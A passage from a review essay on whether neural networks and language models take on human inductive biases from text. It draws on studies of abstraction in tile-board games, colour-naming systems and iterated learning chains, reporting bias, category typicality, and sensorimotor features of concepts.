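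The researchers also needed control boards that had similar statistics but that people had not chosen. They trained a small network on the human boards to predict a covered tile from the others, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then generated the control boards by running the same process with the network instead of people. The human boards had an average of 8.4 red tiles and the control boards 7.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. These controls are needed because a network may learn statistical patterns that go along with an abstract rule without learning the rule, a problem that Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*.

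The boards became a search game. At the start, only one red tile was visible, and the player had to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A partly uncovered board could usually turn out in several ways, so players' choices depended on the patterns they expected. Kumar and colleagues scored players by how many white tiles they uncovered, compared with simply picking a random tile next to a known red one.

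People did better on the human boards than on the controls. Networks trained to play the game did better on the controls, even though they had practised only on human boards. So examples of what people find natural were not enough to give the networks human expectations.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the networks a second task. For each of 500 human boards, they had collected nine to twelve descriptions from people, who often mentioned lines, letters and shapes. A model already trained on text encoded each description as a list of numbers, which the network had to predict while it played. Some other networks predicted encodings of synthetic descriptions that only listed the row and column of every red tile, and others predicted the board itself.

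The table shows how each type of network did on new boards. Kumar and colleagues give the sizes of the differences only in charts of the players' scores. Each p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if there were no real one, so it shows the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

| What the network learned to predict while playing | Boards it did better on | p-value |
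|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Control boards | below 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
| People's descriptions | Human boards | below 0.0001 |
| Programs using only basic commands | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with learned abstractions | Human boards | below 0.0001 |

A network trained with people's descriptions as an extra task did better on the human boards (p below 0.0001) but worse on the control boards (p = 0.021) than a network with no extra task. This is hard to explain as a general benefit of extra training, and it suggests that the descriptions changed which patterns the network expected.

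This is the clearest case in these studies of language changing how a network generalises, because the test boards were new and the comparison networks had the same training boards without people's descriptions. The setup still differs greatly from training a language model on ordinary text, because the descriptions were of the training boards and the network could see those boards. The synthetic descriptions may also have been a weak comparison, since a model trained on ordinary sentences might not encode long lists of coordinates well.

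### Programs that worked as well as language

The main complication is in the last two rows of the table. Kumar and colleagues used DreamCoder, a system that searches for short computer programs, to write programs that drew the boards. The programs controlled a pen with basic commands such as "move forward" and "turn left". In one version, DreamCoder could also save sequences of commands it used often and reuse them as single commands. One of these saved commands drew the U shape that people mentioned in their descriptions.

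Networks that learned to predict DreamCoder's encodings of the boards, without any human language, did better on human boards than on controls, but the difference was clear only when DreamCoder could save new commands. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, and this relationship too was significant only when DreamCoder could save commands.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the important factor is *abstraction*, the use of general concepts to shorten a description. Language would then be only one way to give a network these concepts. They add that synthetic descriptions with the right abstractions might work as well as people's.

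The programs had some human influence, since DreamCoder worked from boards that people had produced and researchers chose its basic commands. But the boards alone cannot explain the effect, because Kumar and colleagues did not find it when they used encodings from another network that had learned to fill in covered tiles on the same boards. The similar results for language and programs also make it less likely that the synthetic descriptions failed only because the text model encoded them badly.

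This makes human-like generalisation weaker evidence that a network inherited its biases from human text. A network under pressure to describe things briefly might arrive at concepts like lines and U shapes by itself, just as people did. Text could still carry human biases to a network, but a network that showed those biases would not necessarily have got them from text.

There is also evidence that language carries only some of people's expectations about such patterns. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) passed seven-by-seven boards along chains of people. In half of the chains, people reproduced each board from memory. In the others, one person described the board in words and the next drew it from the description. The boards became noticeably simpler when they passed through language,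 whereas both kinds of chain should have ended with similar boards if people had the same prior for pictures and for words.

Adding language made less difference for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it works with pictures, whereas people also have visual expectations they do not put into words. The comparison is imperfect because people had to remember each board, while GPT-4 had the image as input when it wrote out the tiles. Some of GPT-4's changes may therefore have been errors in reading the image.

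### A rule or a resemblance

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, came closer to a decisive test of ordinary training on text. Suppose a learner sees that a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", while a blue square is called "wug". A learner who looks for the simplest rule will use colour alone to predict the name, and call a blue circle "wug". A learner who goes by overall resemblance will be undecided, because the blue circle shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug. Both ways of generalising fit all three examples.

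Chan and colleagues first trained transformers on artificial data with no human text. The transformers learned to pick up new names from examples in their input, in a task where rules and resemblance worked equally well. On a problem like the one with the blue circle, the transformers chose each name about equally often, so they were going by resemblance.

When a language model with 70 billion weights was given the names of colours and shapes with invented labels, its answers followed the predictive feature more often than resemblance alone would explain. A model with 7 billion weights did this less, and one with 1 billion hardly did it at all. Enlarging the networks trained on artificial data did not have this effect, though they remained far smaller than the language models.

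The result suggests that training on enough text changes how a model generalises from new examples, not just what it can repeat. But Chan and colleagues produced the same change without text. They trained a transformer on artificial problems that required rules, and it then used rules for new problems too. They suspect that language has this effect because it also follows rules. As with the programs that drew boards, the general structure of the training data may have mattered more than its human origin.

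Using rules is also not specifically human, and the experiment compared networks with each other, not with people. The language model showed a more distinctive preference in a control condition where colour and shape predicted the names equally well. It tended to extend a name to things of the same colour, whereas Barbara Landau and colleagues found in 1988 that young children extend new names for objects mainly by shape. Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because speakers often mention an object's colour, as in "the red cup", but rarely its shape, which "cup" already implies. If so, the model learned which features people mention rather than which ones they use to decide whether something is a cup.

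## Colour names as a test

Researchers have come closer to testing the whole inheritance argument with colour words than with any other part of language. They know how more than a hundred languages divide up the same set of colours, and they have passed invented colour words along chains of people and chains of language models. They also have a mathematical theory of what makes one set of colour words better than another.

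### What colour vocabularies have in common

From 1976 to 1980, Brent Berlin, Paul Kay and William Merrifield collected colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages for the World Color Survey. About 24 speakers of each language named the same 330 colour chips. The chips show 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, along with ten shades from white to black.

Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where one colour ends and the next begins, but some patterns recur. Languages with three colour words usually have one each for light, dark and reddish colours. As Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013) explain in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, colour words also enter languages in a fairly fixed order, so a language with a word for green usually has one for red.

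Kay and Terry Regier tested in 2003 whether these similarities were due to chance. They measured how far the most typical example of each colour word lay from its nearest equivalent in every other language. They made 1,000 altered versions of the data by randomly rotating the languages' colours around the hue circle. The distances were on average 14% larger in the altered versions, so the similarity is real but modest.

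### Chains of people

Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths tested whether learning alone could produce such similarities. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* describes 30 chains of 13 people who passed on invented colour words. Each chain had a limit on its number of words, ranging from two to six. Participants saw six times as many labelled examples as there were words, then labelled all 330 chips from the survey while the examples stayed on the screen. A random selection of their labels became the examples for the next person. Twenty chains began with random labels and ten with neat divisions by hue or lightness.

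In the chains that began randomly, neighbouring colours soon came to share a word. From the fourth generation onwards, there was no significant difference between how closely these languages resembled those in the survey and how closely the survey's languages resembled one another.

Any tidy division of the colours will somewhat resemble the colour categories of a real language, wherever its boundaries fall. The researchers therefore rotated each final system around the hue circle, which moved the boundaries but left the categories just as tidy. The rotated systems matched the survey less well, so tidiness alone could not explain the original systems' match.

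All the participants spoke English, which could also have influenced the results. Nine other English speakers labelled the chips with six English colour words, and their answers were much closer to one another than to the final languages in the chains. The participants in the chains had therefore not simply given English categories new names, but they could still have merged or adjusted those categories. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths say that only a study with speakers of many languages would rule out such an influence. The chains also cannot separate how people learn from how they see, because every participant had human colour vision.

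### Complexity and accuracy

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, describe the trade-off between simple and informative vocabularies with the *information bottleneck*, a theory of how to shorten a message while keeping the information that matters. (This has nothing to do with the bottleneck in iterated learning, where learners hear only part of a language.)

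The theory gives every set of colour words two scores, both in bits. *Complexity* is the amount of information that a speaker's choice of word carries about the meaning the speaker has in mind:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

Here *p(m)* is how often speakers need to express the meaning *m*, *q(w | m)* is the probability that they use the word *w* for it, and *q(w)* is how often they use that word overall. *Accuracy*, written *I(W;U)*, is how much the word tells a listener about the actual colour, *U*. The best system is the one with the lowest value of

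$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

where β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth in bits of complexity.

The theory treats a speaker's idea of a colour as slightly blurred. Suppose speakers talk about only six shades, from white to black, and need each equally often. When they have one shade in mind, half of their belief falls on that shade and a quarter on each of its neighbours. White and black have only one neighbour each, so for them three quarters of the belief falls on the shade itself and a quarter on its neighbour.

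| Colour words | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all six shades | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, for the lighter and darker halves | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Two words, for alternating shades | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Three words, each for two neighbouring shades | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Six words, one for each shade | 2.58 | 1.31 |

Both two-word systems have a complexity of one bit, but the listener learns almost nothing from alternating names, because they separate shades that the speaker can hardly tell apart. Moving from two words to three adds 0.58 bits of complexity and 0.31 bits of accuracy, which is worthwhile if β is above about 1.86. When β is 1.5, the words for lighter and darker have the best score in the table, at −0.09. When β is 2, the three-word system is best, at −0.50. A language with two colour words can therefore be as efficient as one with three, if its speakers need less precision.

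For real colours, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. They found that the languages they studied came close to this limit, and that small changes in β accounted for much of the difference between languages.

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) report in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* that the chains of people also moved towards the limit. In all but two of the colour chains, the final system was more efficient than all 1,000 scrambled versions of it, though almost any tidy system would probably pass that test. More surprisingly, most chains kept several useful distinctions even though the participants never had to communicate. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards informative words, but add that the experiment's design could have produced the effect.

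### How models name colours in English

A model trained on enough text can learn which names go with which colour codes. Web pages often specify a colour with a *hex code*, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes for the survey's 330 colours and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15, once in English and once in Russian.

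Russian speakers use different words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and so did GPT-4 when it answered in Russian. It was given the same colour codes in English and Russian, so the difference between its answers must have come from what it had learned about the two languages. However, GPT-4 put the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy* in a different place from Russian speakers. Its most common answer was *goluboy* for 33 chips and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. In English, its most common answer was turquoise for 46 chips, compared with 15 for English speakers.

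This is good evidence that a model can learn a language's colour categories from text, but the task did not require the model to generalise to new words. Many other models do the task badly. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models from six families, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.0. They gave each model the red, green and blue values of one chip at a time and asked it to choose from 14 English colour names.

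Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to naming the chips as English speakers do, but no model matched English exactly. Many used simpler systems than English, and some smaller models showed no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better, as did models with *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests. One Olmo model and one Qwen model had categories that looked more like those of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey, than those of English.

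Imel and Zaslavsky also tested an Olmo model at different stages of its training. Its match with English colour naming rose only slightly as it trained on up to six trillion tokens of text, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage that included examples of instructions and answers. The model may have learned the colour names earlier but been unable to use them to answer questions. But the second stage also included high-quality academic text, so the cause of the jump is unclear.

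The four best models did much worse when the prompt gave colours as coordinates in CIELAB, a system designed so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences for human vision. The models more likely struggled because text seldom pairs CIELAB coordinates with colour names than because they organise colours differently from the way people see them.

Models that process images do not need codes, but their colour names also differ from people's. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared six such models with human data. On 111 vivid, typical colours, the models gave the human answer 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. The models agreed with people most on the colours people find easiest to name, and less on those where a learner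 has more freedom in choosing a name.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also let the models name 957 colours in their own words. All the models used the same 21 terms, which made up about two thirds of their answers. Some called many different shades "blue", while others added words like "light" and "dark". Across nine languages, the models performed much better in English and Chinese. The language model inside each system affected the names independently of the part that processes images, so some of the differences probably came from text rather than from how the systems analyse colour.

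### Chains of models

To test whether language models had only memorised English colour names, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the human chains with four models that had done well in English (Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5). Each generation used a new prompt. The prompts never mentioned colour. They listed sets of three numbers, called "features", with invented words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu" as labels. The model then labelled all 330 chips. For languages with two to six words, the chains started from the same random examples as the human chains.

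All four models turned the random labels into systems that were more efficient and more like real languages. As in the human chains, most of the improvement came in about the first four generations. Gemini's final systems covered nearly the same range of complexity as the languages in the survey. The other three models settled on simpler systems, although many of their chains became more complex before losing distinctions.

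The rotation test gave a clear result only for Gemini, whose systems became significantly less efficient and less like real languages when the researchers moved the colour boundaries. The test was inconclusive for the other three models, so their systems may have resembled human ones mainly because they were tidy.

Imel and Zaslavsky also ran the chains with a simple program that gave each colour the label of the nearest example, judging distance by the red, green and blue values. In chains with 14 words, Gemini's systems were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, while the other models' systems were less human-like. This comparison would be more convincing in chains with fewer words. With 14, the prompt contained 84 examples, and even Gemini often mislabelled those examples when asked about them again.

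The chains' results also depended on the set-up. The prompts included the model's ten most recent answers, as a rough substitute for a person's short-term memory, and without them the chains more often ended with one word for everything. Four smaller models, with three to seven billion weights, did much worse even with these answers: of their 20 chains, 19 ended with a single word and one with two. A simple final system could therefore reflect trouble using the examples rather than a preference for few categories. The models' chains all began with random labels, so they lack the check that Xu, Dowman and Griffiths made by starting some human chains from neat divisions.

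Gemini's systems were more efficient and closer to the survey's languages than those in the human chains. This may be because people made more careless mistakes. But if the chains measured the same bias in both, Gemini would seem to have a stronger bias than the people it supposedly inherited it from.

### A test with circles

Colour codes are common in text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also tested Gemini on 64 Shepard circles, which differ in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when the prompt gave each circle's size and angle as two numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that, unlike colour codes, such pairs of numbers probably never appear in text with a visual meaning. This suggests that Gemini's success with colours depended partly on recognising the codes, even though the prompt called them "features".

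When Gemini saw pictures of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations and depended on both size and angle. Imel and colleagues examined 12 human chains from an earlier experiment that used the same kind of circles and also gave participants four words. None of these chains ended up using both size and angle. Eight divided the circles only by angle, two divided them only by size, and two made no distinctions.

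This difference is informative because neither way of dividing the circles fits them better than the other. People tend to attend to one feature at a time when they form categories, and Gemini did not show this bias. The follow-up was small, though, and Imel and Zaslavsky did not measure how efficient Gemini's categories were.

### Text, compression or the input

The models may have produced the colour results by drawing on categories they had learned from text. The invented words do not rule this out, because a model that recognises the numbers as colours could group them by the names it already knows, then merge groups if there are too few labels. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths cite earlier work in which English speakers who divided up colours produced systems consistent with the proposed universals. A model that has learned English categories and which of them are most alike could presumably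 do the same.

Any learner under pressure to keep its words simple and useful might also reach similar systems. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had pairs of networks play a game without any human language. One network saw a colour and sent a word, and the other used the word to pick that colour out of two. The networks could have used over 1,000 words, but they developed efficient systems about as complex as human ones. When the researchers let messages vary continuously instead of using separate words, the systems became more complex and eventually inefficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficiency comes from communicating with separate words, not from human biology.

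However, efficient systems need not be human-like. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by choosing random colours as the centres of categories. All were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% did not closely resemble any language in the survey. Good compression is therefore not enough to show that a model categorises colours as people do.

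Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier then combined learning with communication. In each generation, a new speaker network learned from 300 examples of the previous speaker's colour names, and a new listener network learned from the speaker. The two played a game in which the listener guessed which colour the speaker was naming, and closer guesses earned more reward.

These networks reached efficient systems that were within the human range of complexity and more like real languages than the artificial systems were. When the researchers started the process from the 302 artificial systems that looked least human, the average distance to the closest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical. Learning without communication often led to systems that were too simple, including about 6% with a single word. Communication without new generations often led to systems more complex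 than any in the survey.

The most efficient three-word system under the information bottleneck differs from the three-word systems in the survey, but most of the networks' three-word systems resembled the surveyed ones. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that cultural evolution reaches a slightly less efficient system more easily than the most efficient one.

Neither study used human text, so inheritance from text cannot explain the results. But human perception still had some influence, because the networks in both studies received colours as CIELAB coordinates, which place colours close together if people find them similar. The reward in Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier's game depended on the same distances. A network could therefore arrive at human-like categories just by grouping nearby colours.

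The shape of the input is thus a third possible explanation, and other simulations support it. Baronchelli and colleagues simulated agents playing communication games to name hues. When the agents could distinguish hues about as well as people can at each point in the spectrum, their languages matched the statistics of the World Color Survey. When the agents had arbitrary patterns of sensitivity, a match was not guaranteed. In *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) likewise obtained categories resembling the survey's from colour stimuli that reflected the limits of human perception.

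Networks given human-like input can still lose human colour categories, even after learning them directly from people. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026), Zhang, Ürker and colleagues trained networks on English speakers' colour names, with CIELAB coordinates as input, and then had them play a communication game. The networks' categories became scattered, so that a colour between two greens might not count as green. The problem was smaller when each speaker had many listeners, probably because private conventions between two partners were then less useful.

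The shape of the input may explain most of what happened in the chains for Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The rotation test was inconclusive for all three, and at least with 14 words they did worse than a program that only compared distances. Gemini's results need a further explanation, which could be knowledge of colours or a bias towards efficient categories. Its trouble with the circles presented as numbers suggests that knowledge played a large part. Gemini was also trained on images, so some of that knowledge may not have come from text.

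### How to tell them apart

Imel and Zaslavsky say the origin of the models' bias is unclear, and name training data, instruction tuning and model size as possible sources. An easy first test would be to repeat their chains with the red and blue values swapped in every prompt. The distances between colours would stay the same, so a learner that relied only on the shape of the input would form the same categories. A model that recognised the numbers as colour codes would treat red as blue and put its category boundaries in the wrong places.

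This would show whether existing models use knowledge of colour, but not where that knowledge came from. To find the source, researchers could train two identical models on text alone, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the hue of every colour code moved a sixth of the way around the hue circle. In the altered text, the word "red" would appear with codes for yellow. Both models would then go through the same chains with invented words. If the categories come from text, the second model's boundaries should move by about as much as the codes. If they come from compression or the shape of the input, both models should produce the same systems.

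Separating those last two explanations would require a third model never trained on human text, such as one trained on the output of random programs. Its chains could use ordinary colour values in one condition and stretched values in another, with the greens further apart and the reds closer together. The shape of the input should determine where the boundaries fall, so stretching the values should move the boundaries. A general bias towards compression should make the model's systems more efficient than those of the nearest-example program in both conditions.

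The main obstacle is model size. The smaller models lost nearly all their words within 13 generations, so the experiment would probably need several models with tens of billions of weights, each trained from scratch.

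## Which parts of human concepts reach text and which do not

Colour is an unusually favourable case for inheritance because web pages attach exact codes to colour names, but the last premise of the inheritance argument covers human concepts in general, such as bird, bottle and justice. People use a concept to recognise things of a kind, judge how alike they are and guess what else is true of them. Text records how people use the word for a concept, and that use can differ from the concept itself.

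### Names and similarity

In a 1999 study by Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues, speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 ordinary containers. The three languages divided the containers differently. One Chinese word covered many objects that English speakers split between "bottle" and "jar", while Spanish speakers used more names than either other group. But when the participants sorted the same containers by similarity, the three groups agreed far more closely than they had on names.

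English speakers do not find bottles and jars less alike than Chinese speakers do, although these vocabularies suggest that they do. The names probably differ because each language extends its old words to new objects one at a time. If a company that sells sauce in bottles switches to a squat plastic tub, customers may go on asking for a bottle of sauce. After many accidents like this, two groups with the same sense of similarity can end up with quite different words.

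A network trained on text can learn about containers from more than their names. People also write about what a container holds, what it is made of and how it closes, and a network could use these descriptions to work out that some jars are much like bottles. Most large models are also trained on many languages, so they could in principle separate what the languages have in common from what is peculiar to each. But the agreement about similarity doesn't have to come from a shared bias, since some groupings may have been obvious from the containers themselves.

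### What writers leave out

People seldom say what their listeners already know. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, an unspoken rule of conversation is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. As a result, text gives a distorted picture of how common things are, which researchers call *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which the news mentions far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycles may crash more often.

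Sheep show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of one white sheep in a hundred but of every second black one. If *p(c)* is the share of sheep with colour *c* and *m(c)* is how often writers mention that colour when they write about such a sheep, then the share of mentions that go to each colour is

$$p(c \mid \text{mentioned}) = \frac{m(c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} m(c')\,p(c')}$$

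Suppose 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and writers mention the colour of 1% of white sheep and 50% of black sheep. White sheep then contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and black sheep 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so 72% of the sheep whose colour appears in text are black. A reader who knew *m(c)*, the rate at which writers mention each colour, could correct for this by dividing each colour's frequency in text by *m(c)*. People can do this roughly because they know what other people find too obvious to mention, but a network has to learn it.

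In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black. This is an especially hard case because many uses of "black sheep" in text are the idiom for a disreputable relative.

Early language models seemed to inherit reporting bias about colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested for this using people's judgments of the typical colours of objects. Google's collection of digitised books contains "green banana" much more often than "yellow banana", and when researchers asked the model RoBERTa what colour most bananas are, its first choice was green.

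Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. They asked the models to choose the typical colour of 521 objects from 11 options. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots, people agree on a single colour, so writers have little reason to mention it. The table shows how often each model's first choice matched people's most common answer. GPT-3 and PaLM received five worked examples first, while RoBERTa had an easier test because its score came from the best of ten wordings.

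| Source of the answer | Weights | All objects | Objects with one colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of phrases in Google's books | – | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | about 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% |

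Between the smallest and largest versions of PaLM, the correlation between the model's answers and people's judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. If the larger models had only memorised phrases better, their answers should have moved closer to the counts. Liu and colleagues point out that the counts cover only phrases of two or three words. To recover from text what these counts get wrong, the larger models may have remembered longer passages that state the usual colour outright, or learned that a sentence containing "most" describes the ordinary case.

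Scale has done less to correct some other omissions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) study *vision-language models*, which train on images paired with text. They argue that someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, 0.2% describe what comes before or after, and 0.1% mention what is absent. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

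On tests of these skills and of counting, open models scored an average of 54 points below people unless their training had included suitable data. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Asking caption writers for the missing information did help. With the right instructions, they mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often for the same pictures. The training collections that Kamath and colleagues examined were used for models from 2024 or earlier, so these results are better evidence about what captions leave out than about what the newest models can do.

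They also suggest why colour is easier. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from the things people do describe and apply it to the things they don't. "Before" is harder to transfer this way because the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. If this is right, a model can fill a gap in text when it can build the missing fact from parts that people mention elsewhere.

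### Boundaries without typicality

Nearly everyone agrees that robins and penguins are both birds and that a robin is the better example. Psychologists call this *typicality*, and it affects how people generalise. In 1975 Lance Rips told people that one species on an island had caught a new disease. They expected more of the other species to catch the disease if the first species was typical of its category than if it was unusual.

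A learner could use the word "bird" perfectly and still have the wrong sense of typicality. Suppose two learners score how birdlike an animal is and call it a bird if it scores above two. Both give three points for feathers, but Learner A adds one for flying, which Learner B ignores.

| Animal | Feathers | Flies | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Penguin | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
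| Bat | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Both learners call the robin and the penguin birds and exclude the bat and the dog. But if they learn that robins carry some parasite, learner B will expect it to be just as common in penguins, while learner A will have doubts. A list of the animals people call birds could not show which learner is more like a person.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of structure in more than 40 models. They compared the models with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. A model represents each word as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and words that the model treats similarly tend to have similar lists. The researchers grouped items with similar embeddings and measured how well these groups matched the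 human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Size mattered little. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that do little more than record which words occur near each other, did about as well as modern language models. The rough boundaries of human categories are evidently easy to find in text, even for a learner with very simple biases.

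Most models, however, captured typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. Among the models they highlight, BERT had the highest correlation, at 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories generally matched people's ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

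This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a model might place "robin" and "penguin" equally close to "bird" in its input embeddings yet correctly answer which is the more typical bird. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the leading commercial models could not be tested.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. But they measured efficiency partly by how tightly the embeddings in each group cluster, and they formed the models' groups with a procedure that makes clusters as tight as it can. Human categories would likely score worse on this measure even if the model represented them well.

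Reporting bias might still make typicality hard to learn. Writers have more reason to explain that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, so explicit statements of category membership may be more common for unusual members. A network would then have to learn typicality from less direct evidence, such as what writers say about "a bird" when they don't name the species.

### Smell, touch and movement

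Some of what people know about a flower comes from smelling it and touching its petals. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this knowledge models have. They used two existing sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters for about 4,442 words. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were not directly about the senses or the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much people experience a thing through actions of the hand or leg.

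The models did best on the features least related to the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives these correlations between the two OpenAI models' ratings and people's average ratings.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features not about the senses or movement (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Features about the senses or movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
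| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model was further from a typical person than another person would be. In 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model was further away. The same was true of four of 24 comparisons for the senses and two of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. This pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was, so abstract words did not explain it.

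They suggest that movement may have been hardest either because writers rarely describe it or because people's knowledge of it depends on having a body. The first would be another case of reporting bias, since people who write about opening a jar rarely mention how their wrists moved. The ratings cannot separate the two explanations because they test knowledge of facts about human experience, which a model could get right without having the experience if enough people had written about it.

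### Knowing a feature and using it

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared this with a task that leaves the choice open. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They then sorted the answers by whether they concerned the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, or mere association with other words. People had already done the same task for 293 of these words.

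The researchers tested whether the words that prompted each kind of answer from people also prompted it from the models. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people, but in response to different words. The models were also much more similar to one another than to people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

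The people in this experiment spoke German and the models worked with English translations, which could explain some of the difference. A second experiment used 236 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers. The best correlation was again low, at 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Another language model sorted the answers in both experiments, but when the researchers sorted the answers of three models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014.

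When the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 named features, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best reached a correlation of 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside two Gemma models that correlated with people's ratings, mostly at 0.6 to 0.8. The models therefore encoded much about which concepts people connect with feeling or social life, but did not mention it as people do.

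This is close to the difference between repeating a human pattern and using it to generalise. If a person thinks of justice in terms of anger or relief, those feelings can influence which new cases the person counts as unjust. A model that mentions those feelings only when asked may apply the concept to new cases differently, though these experiments did not test that.

Chlapanis and colleagues think that training on prediction from text naturally produces too many word associations, and they doubt that larger models or better text will help. Instruction tuning is another possible cause. An assistant that has learned to give dictionary-like answers would mention few feelings, however many its training text contained. Running the same task on models that have not been instruction-tuned would show which explanation is better.

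### Adding pictures

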